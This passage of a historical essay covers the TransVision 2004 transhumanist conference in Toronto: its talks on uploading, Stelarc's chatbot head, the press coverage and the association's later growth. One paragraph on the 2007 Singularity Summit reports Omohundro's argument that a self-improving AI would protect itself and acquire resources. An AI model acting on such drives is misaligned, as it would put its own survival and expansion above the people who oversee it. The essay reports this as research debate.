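Two other speakers discussed uploading. According to Larratt's summary in BME's *TransVision 2004 Coverage*, Torsten Nahm, from Bonn, thought ageing was a good reason to stop being biological. He argued that people in digital form could live forever, back themselves up and experiment with different lives. But he added that we first have to decide whether moving from one form to the other involves death as well as rebirth.

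The difficulty is easiest to see if the scan leaves the original person unharmed. The upload remembers that person's childhood and believes it has just woken up inside a computer. But the original is still lying in the scanner, and killing them now would look like murder. Someone who thinks memory and character make a person who they are can say that the upload is the same person, while someone who thinks survival requires an unbroken physical process will say that it is a new person with copied memories. The answer matters for Nahm's backups, because a backup saves its owner's life only if the restored copy is the owner.

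Ben Hyink discussed the practical side of the same problem, which is how to keep someone alive and conscious while they move into a new body. His talk was about preserving the integrity of the network during the transfer, though he ran out of time before covering everything. One common proposal is to replace the brain a few cells at a time, so that the person never stops existing. This feels safer than scanning and copying, but if both methods end with exactly the same program running on the same computer, it is hard to explain why the person would survive only the gradual one.

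Allen Randall's "Quantum Miracles and Immortality" started from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If a person faced death on each of ten quantum coin tosses, they would survive in only one branch in 1,024, but in that branch they would remember ten lucky escapes. Nobody experiences the branches in which they are dead, so, the argument goes, everyone should expect to find themselves still alive.

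Larratt enjoyed the talk but could not tell whether it was serious or a joke. Its argument is bad. Many physicists reject the many-worlds interpretation, and even if it is true, the person dies in nearly all the branches, leaving behind the people who loved them. Every survivor remembers surviving, but this would also be true in a single world, where it wouldn't make anyone immortal.

Max More also spoke, but the excerpts from Werking's report in Fight Aging! do not include the title or subject of his talk. He was thinking about technological risk that summer. In an interview that the Extropy Institute advertised in July, he argued that people must forecast better to avoid "costly, even deadly, errors of judgment", and recommended tested methods such as role-playing over expert opinion. Nothing connects the interview to his Toronto talk.

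### Stelarc's talking head

The only AI described in the reports as running in the auditorium was a chatbot. Stelarc stood in front of a huge computer-generated model of his own head while the audience asked it questions. A program called ALICE chose its replies, which it gave in a booming voice that reminded Dvorsky of Stephen Hawking's speech generator "on steroids".

ALICE answers questions by matching patterns, without needing to understand the words. Its developers write many patterns and pair each one with a reply. When somebody types a question, the program finds the pattern that fits the words most closely and returns its reply, sometimes with a few of the questioner's own words put in. A pattern can have a gap that any words will fill, so one that begins "what do you think of" can match a question on any topic. If the developers have also written a pattern for "what do you think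 of death", the program uses that one instead. Other rules rewrite a complicated question as a simpler one, which the program then tries to match.

NOW Toronto reports that Stelarc told the audience to ask the head what it thought of birth and death. It answered, "Death is an outmoded evolutionary strategy," and added that the body must become immortal to adapt. Stelarc had suggested the question and had long maintained that the human body is obsolete, so he probably knew roughly what the answer would be.

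The head was part of a show that covered his career, from hanging by hooks through his skin to building walking machines that looked like insects. In his "Ping Body" performances, people had moved his muscles over the internet using electrodes. He gave the NOW reporter a milder version. The reporter's arm rose by itself, and it felt like small grubs were burrowing into the biceps.

Stelarc told the audience that humans have always been both zombies and cyborgs. He said we are cyborgs because we have always used technology to extend the reach of our bodies, and zombies because no separate mind lives inside them. The chatbot head was a good example of something that talks with nobody inside, but it is much weaker evidence that people are like that too, since its sentences came from people.

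Steve Mann, the other star of the conference, did not much like artificial intelligence. He told NOW that he preferred the "mediation" of human intelligence, in which machines make the brain and body easier to use and an ordinary human stays at the centre. He had also called himself a "cyborg Luddite". The Singularity Institute's bulletin had listed brain–computer interfaces among the routes to the Singularity, so the institute could have seen Mann's work as a modest step along one of them. But the institute worked on AI because it thought AI would probably come first, and Mann's preference for human intelligence, however sensible, did not address that prediction.

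### The Singularity Summits

Some earlier transhumanist conferences had covered AI more. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* lists a 1997 panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or all at once, with Hanson among the speakers. In 2001 the institute held a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", with Yudkowsky and Sandberg, at a conference the Singularity Institute helped sponsor. The emphasis on art and culture in Toronto probably explains part of the difference.

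The subject got its own meeting in 2006, when the first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford on 13 May. The institute was a co-sponsor, and when Fight Aging! gave it too much of the credit, Emerson pointed out that the summit was a Stanford event. Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011) puts the attendance at 1,300, many times the Toronto audience. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the keynote, and the other speakers included Yudkowsky, More and Bostrom.

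IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) shows that Bostrom used the definition and the four categories from his 2002 paper. He now listed badly programmed superintelligence second among the bangs, after nanotechnological weapons, though he called the listing somewhat arbitrary. The estimates he quoted for the total risk ranged from his own 25 per cent to the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 per cent within a century. Bostrom admitted that these numbers were more or less guesses, and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. But he argued that even a 1 per cent chance would deserve far more attention than it was getting.

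To explain the neglect, he described an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. They offered $80 on average to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people barely notice the difference between 2,000 birds and 200,000, they may also fail to notice how much worse extinction is than an ordinary disaster. Bostrom thought several things might help, including friendly AI research, disease surveillance and asteroid tracking. AI was a fairly small part of the talk, despite its title.

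Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that about 600 people attended the second summit, in San Francisco in September 2007. His column on Toronto had not mentioned AI as a danger, but this one was almost entirely about it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would try to use resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources and find creative new ways to pursue its goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, so the drive to acquire resources is a general reason to expect the kind of trouble in Bostrom's calculator example.

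The speakers disagreed about what to do. Omohundro wanted to teach AIs our highest values. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the ancient Greeks had built their values into an AI, it would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. James Hughes, who had been in Toronto as secretary of the WTA, suggested that perhaps only governments should own such machines, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey trusted governments less and doubted that anyone could stop others from building AIs in secret. He concluded that everyone should hope the Singularity Institute would build a friendly one first.

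The institute ran its last summit in October 2012 and then sold the event to Singularity University. According to Timelines, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, then cut back its public outreach to concentrate on mathematical research into Friendly AI.

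## Attendance, press coverage and the association's growth

About 175 people attended at least part of TransVision 2004, by the organiser's figures. Dvorsky counted about 125 registrants, including journalists, and about 50 more who came to see Mann and Stelarc. Most of the other published numbers fit this fairly well. Bailey's figure of "some 125" matches the registrations and may have come from the organisers. The "gathering of 100" in NOW Toronto seems to be the audience at Stelarc's session, which Dvorsky put at about 150, and both numbers were probably guesses. America, a Jesuit weekly, gave 150 for the whole conference. Its report came out on 25 October, after Dvorsky's column, and the figure may have come from there.

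Larratt described a much emptier event in BME, writing that many of the talks he attended had fewer than 20 people in the auditorium and that few people besides the speakers seemed to be there. His account is compatible with 125 registrations. Sessions probably ran in parallel, and the 50 extra visitors came for two performers, so a talk on ageing or uploading could easily have drawn only 20 people to a room built for far more.

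### The press coverage

Dvorsky counted about 20 journalists, or roughly one registrant in six. Two film crews also attended, one from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) and one that the Immortality Institute, a life-extension group, had planned to bring.

The Toronto Star's preview seems to survive only in the passage that Fight Aging! quoted, which is about Aubrey de Grey's plan to defeat ageing. Fight Aging! campaigns for longer lives and would naturally have picked that passage, so the full article may have covered other topics. De Grey told the Star that lack of funds held him back more than public qualms did.

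Reports of the conference garbled this point about money. In a comment under Kip Werking's report in Fight Aging!, de Grey explained that $100 million a year for ten years was only the budget for mice, with a 90 per cent chance of success. He expected success in mice to convince the public and make funding practically unlimited. Humans would then take another 15 years, with a 50 per cent chance of success. Together, the two periods make up the 25 years in Bailey's column. The 25-year forecast therefore probably depended on funding for the mouse research, a condition Bailey left out.

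Bailey's column for *Reason*, published on 11 August, was the friendliest of the journalists' reports, although he called Mann "rather creepy". Bailey didn't mention in it that he had given the address at the awards banquet, though *Reason* had printed a shorter version of the speech the week before. Hughes, the WTA's executive director, considered Bailey part of the movement, and his lecture slides *(Trans)humanism & Biopolitics* (2005) listed him beside Max More under the libertarian transhumanism of the 1990s. The column spread more widely than the other reports. The blog Boing Boing linked to it in a post titled *World Transhumanist Association's annual conference wrap-up*, but reprinted only the passage on Mark Walker's "genetic virtue", so some of the blog's readers probably knew the conference only for a plan to choose embryos by character.

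Bailey ended with a reply to Wesley J. Smith, a critic of cloning and a consultant to a conservative American bioethics group. In July the Center for Bioethics and Culture (2004) had published a warning by Smith to advertise its own conference on "Technosapiens". Smith called transhumanism "explicitly eugenic". He wrote that its supporters claimed a right to design their children's genes and had emerged just when belief in the sanctity of human life was weak. To preserve the equal dignity of all human life, he wrote, "we will have to resist".

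Bailey asked, "Resist longer and happier lives, better health, stronger bodies, and smarter brains?" He added, "And so what?" after agreeing that transhumanists claimed the right Smith described.

This is funny, but it barely answers Smith, who feared that people who redesign their descendants will stop treating everyone as equals. The benefits on Bailey's list don't rule that out. A better reply would have been that people are already born with very unequal abilities and we still think they have equal rights, so it isn't obvious why equality should depend on leaving genes alone. Smith was also less militant than the quotation makes him sound. He wanted people to act through democratic institutions and to keep the benefits of biotechnology. According to Hughes's slides, the speakers at the Technosapiens conferences of 2003 and 2004 even included Nick Bostrom.

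Stephen Humphrey wrote the NOW article, according to Transhumanism Wiki's *George Dvorsky*. He was more sceptical than Bailey and more interested in the people. He noted that nobody at the conference was noticeably superhuman. One man showed him a bracelet with the number of a cryonics company that would try to collect the man's body within 24 hours of death and freeze his head. Humphrey called this a leap of faith and claimed that no living tissue had ever recovered from liquid nitrogen. That was wrong, since fertility clinics store embryos in it, but nobody has revived a frozen human brain.

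Humphrey also asked about eugenics, which Bailey had not discussed. Most transhumanists avoided the word, and Simon Smith called it "tainted", but some passionately wanted to reclaim it. In 2002 the WTA had dissociated itself from a man calling himself Marcus Eugenicus, who had posted links to racialist groups on its web ring and later founded a group for breeding a superior race. Humphrey thought the people in Toronto seemed quite reasonable by comparison. He concluded that the new technologies were at least worth discussing.

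He was the only one to connect the meeting with Canadian law. In March 2004 Parliament had passed an act banning all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos to obtain stem cells matched to a particular patient. Dvorsky favoured careful regulation of cloning but told him that the ban went too far.

The report in *America* was the most serious criticism. Its writer thought that transhumanism challenged every faith that sees a human being as more than a biological product, and worried that the conference made transhumanist beliefs easily accessible to students, who made up many of the non-members there. The writer relied partly on a Catholic participant, the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel, who had argued in a Catholic bioethics journal that nanotechnology is only a tool. He thought that some enhancements will seem good but degrade us as persons, and that society should prohibit or discourage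 them, but he admitted that they are difficult to recognise. This leaves a large gap in his argument, because a transhumanist could accept the principle and still disagree about every case.

America also covered Robert Logan, who explained Marshall McLuhan's law that every medium enhances something, makes something else obsolete, replicates something and finally reverses into its opposite. Computers, for example, improve how people handle information, replace typewriters, replicate libraries and eventually produce information overload. The writer saw this as a reason to be cautious about enhancement in general, and urged Catholics to talk to transhumanists much as they would to members of another religion.

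But the article exaggerated how extreme transhumanists were. It said they wanted "no limits whatever" on new technologies, but also reported that Hughes would accept limits for physical safety. It also described them as mostly atheists "with a libertarian bent". When the WTA surveyed 550 members in March 2005, 9 per cent chose "libertarian" and 11 per cent chose "social democrat/democratic socialist". The libertarian share rises to 14 per cent if it includes anarcho-capitalists, followers of Ayn Rand and believers in a minimal state. Less than a year later, Hughes (2006) responded to the opposite suspicion in *Politics of the WTA*, assuring an Extropian email list that the association was "not socialist in any sense".

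Larratt wrote for people with tattoos, piercings and implants, and warned them on his blog, Zentastic, that his report was "a little bit more nerdy" than usual. He liked nearly everyone he met, but he thought Mann's awkward manner and ugly websites showed why such ideas stayed inside geek culture, and he advised scientists to learn marketing. He argued that body modification had succeeded partly because it was "cool and accessible".

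Just before the conference, the director Marc de Guerre contacted Dvorsky about a CBC documentary and wanted to make him its "anchor", according to a blog post quoted in Fight Aging!. A crew was to follow Dvorsky throughout the conference, with a formal interview a few weeks later. Dvorsky called this "a huge victory". There is no known record that the CBC broadcast the film. An online filmography, *Marc de Guerre*, lists *A Perfect Fake* for 2005 and *Gamer Revolution* for 2007 but nothing about the conference. The list may be incomplete, and the CBC could have used the footage in another programme, but it seems more likely that de Guerre never finished the film.

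None of the reports treated AI as a danger. *America* had one sentence on the creation of beings more intelligent than people, and it named three of the co-sponsors but not the Singularity Institute. From the press coverage alone, a reader would have thought that transhumanism was about the human body.

### Did the meeting succeed?

Dvorsky was proud of the programme but miserable about the turnout. While watching Stelarc, he imagined that for every empty seat someone was at home watching reality television. He insisted that he and Simon Smith had tried to attract an audience. *Wired* and local listings had carried the event, the Star had written about it, and local radio had broadcast an interview with Mann the day before. "But while word got out, the public failed to respond," he wrote. Larratt, however, called the conference "utterly unpromoted".

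Both descriptions make sense if the promotion reached journalists better than it reached anyone else. The local group had planned to attract press attention from the start. The Toronto Transhumanist Association's *Inaugural Meeting Summary*, from August 2002, records that the members agreed to become a "media go-to point". They noted that Toronto had three major newspapers and the CBC's headquarters, and that Smith had worked in journalism. Journalists did cover the conference two years later, but much of the coverage appeared afterward, too late to attract attendees. Readers who became interested beforehand still had to pay a fee of $100 or more and find the building.

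Dvorsky also blamed the public for not coming, but most of the association's own members didn't come either. The WTA had nearly 3,000 members, two-thirds of them in the United States, according to the magazine *America*. Even if every registrant had been a member, only about one member in 24 would have attended. Travel is expensive, and most members of most associations skip the annual conference, but the low turnout among members makes the public's absence unsurprising.

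Anders Sandberg was more cheerful. He had attended every TransVision since 1998 and told Dvorsky that the conferences were "growing by leaps and bounds". He remembered when a TransVision was just some friends chatting in a hotel lobby. The conferences had clearly grown since the first, which had planned for about 27 guests. But neither man gave a figure for the previous year's conference at Yale, so it is unclear whether Toronto was larger. Sandberg was partly talking about quality, too, since he was amazed that Mann's presentation had worked at all.

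The famous speakers drew the 50 extra visitors, as the organisers had hoped. Carmine Franzese, a neurotherapist who had driven from New York, told Dvorsky that Mann and Stelarc were the two speakers he would have chosen. It is less clear whether such visitors stayed interested. In October 2006 the Toronto group showed a documentary on greater-than-human AI that included interviews with Bostrom and others. *TTA screening of "Building Gods"* (2006), a post on Dvorsky's blog Sentient Developments, reports an audience of 20 to 25, mostly from the secular and humanist groups. Dvorsky felt fortunate to have that many.

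Larratt also complained that transhumanists congratulated one another on their cleverness and saved their criticism for outsiders. The evidence for this is mixed. Dale Carrico had announced a talk on his fellow technophiles' bad metaphors, and the audience argued with Walker. But when Toth-Fejel told the conference that transhumanism was partly a product of a secular humanism that "blindly rejects God" and dehumanises people, America reports that nobody commented. The audience may have been polite, but it was strange for a room full of atheists not to object. Larratt still urged his readers to attend such events, because the speakers he disagreed with most had made him think hardest.

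### The association after Toronto

The WTA was still young in 2004. It had incorporated as a non-profit in 2002 and introduced dues that January. The World Transhumanist Association's *WTA Officers and Membership* set them at $25 a year, or $10 for students, the unemployed, the retired and people in developing countries. Only those who paid became full members with a say in governance. By December there were enough local chapters for Simon Smith and Mike Latorra to start an online group for chapter officers, which the World Transhumanist Association's *WTA News December 16, 2002* (2002) announced.

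Hughes's slides list "30 chapters, 3000 members" for the association in 2005, about the same membership as *America* reported in October 2004. These are round numbers, and neither source separates people who paid dues from those who had only signed up.

NOW's claim that the WTA had branches in "upwards of a hundred countries" is wrong, since 30 chapters cannot cover 100 countries. SourceWatch's undated wiki page *Humanity+* gives an even lower count of nearly two dozen local groups "formed or forming", plus a dozen affiliated organisations. Humphrey may have heard that the WTA had *members* in a hundred countries. This is possible because about 1,000 members lived outside the United States, though many of those countries would have had only a handful.

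In 2004 Hughes became the WTA's executive director, and he and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. Bostrom chaired both organisations and Hughes directed both. In November 2006 Hughes resigned from the WTA post to put more effort into the IEET, and Giulio Prisco replaced him, according to Sentient Developments' *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006). Hughes stayed on as secretary of the board.

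The conferences continued to change with their hosts. José Luis Cordeiro, who had complained in Toronto that information flows out of America but rarely in, organised the next one in Caracas in July 2005, on technology for the developing world. The August 2006 conference in Helsinki was about human enhancement. Its organisers wrote that most participants considered it "wildly successful", and they put recordings of the talks online. Similar recordings from Toronto would have made that conference much easier to document.

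The 2007 conference in Chicago had the celebrities Dvorsky had wanted, including Ray Kurzweil and the actors William Shatner and Ed Begley Jr. The same group as before, the Center for Bioethics and Culture, criticized it. Its *who has the words of eternal life* (2007) complained that a small elite, mostly white, educated men, was holding the debates that would set policy. It also accused transhumanists of believing naively in perfection and of denying the value of caring for the weak. The last charge fits Larratt, who wanted to improve the best humans first, but it fits Hughes poorly, since his slides call for universal health insurance that would cover enhancements, and for research on vaccines and clean water for poor countries.

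AI was a bigger topic in Chicago than in the reports from Toronto. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, was there, and Dvorsky (2007) admitted to being nervous about meeting him. Sandberg spoke on whole-brain emulation, the scan-and-copy route to uploading. He thought the order of the inventions would affect how suddenly emulations arrive. If scanning and simulation come first and computers are still too slow, emulations will arrive gradually as the hardware improves. If scanning comes last, fast computers will already exist when someone completes the first good scan, and emulations could appear very quickly, leaving society much less time to prepare. Sandberg also noted that little was driving large-scale scanning forward, which makes the second order a bit more likely.

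The WTA renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008. Its executive director today is Natasha Vita-More. In 2004 she was president of the Extropy Institute and gave the talk in Toronto that Larratt called rubbish.
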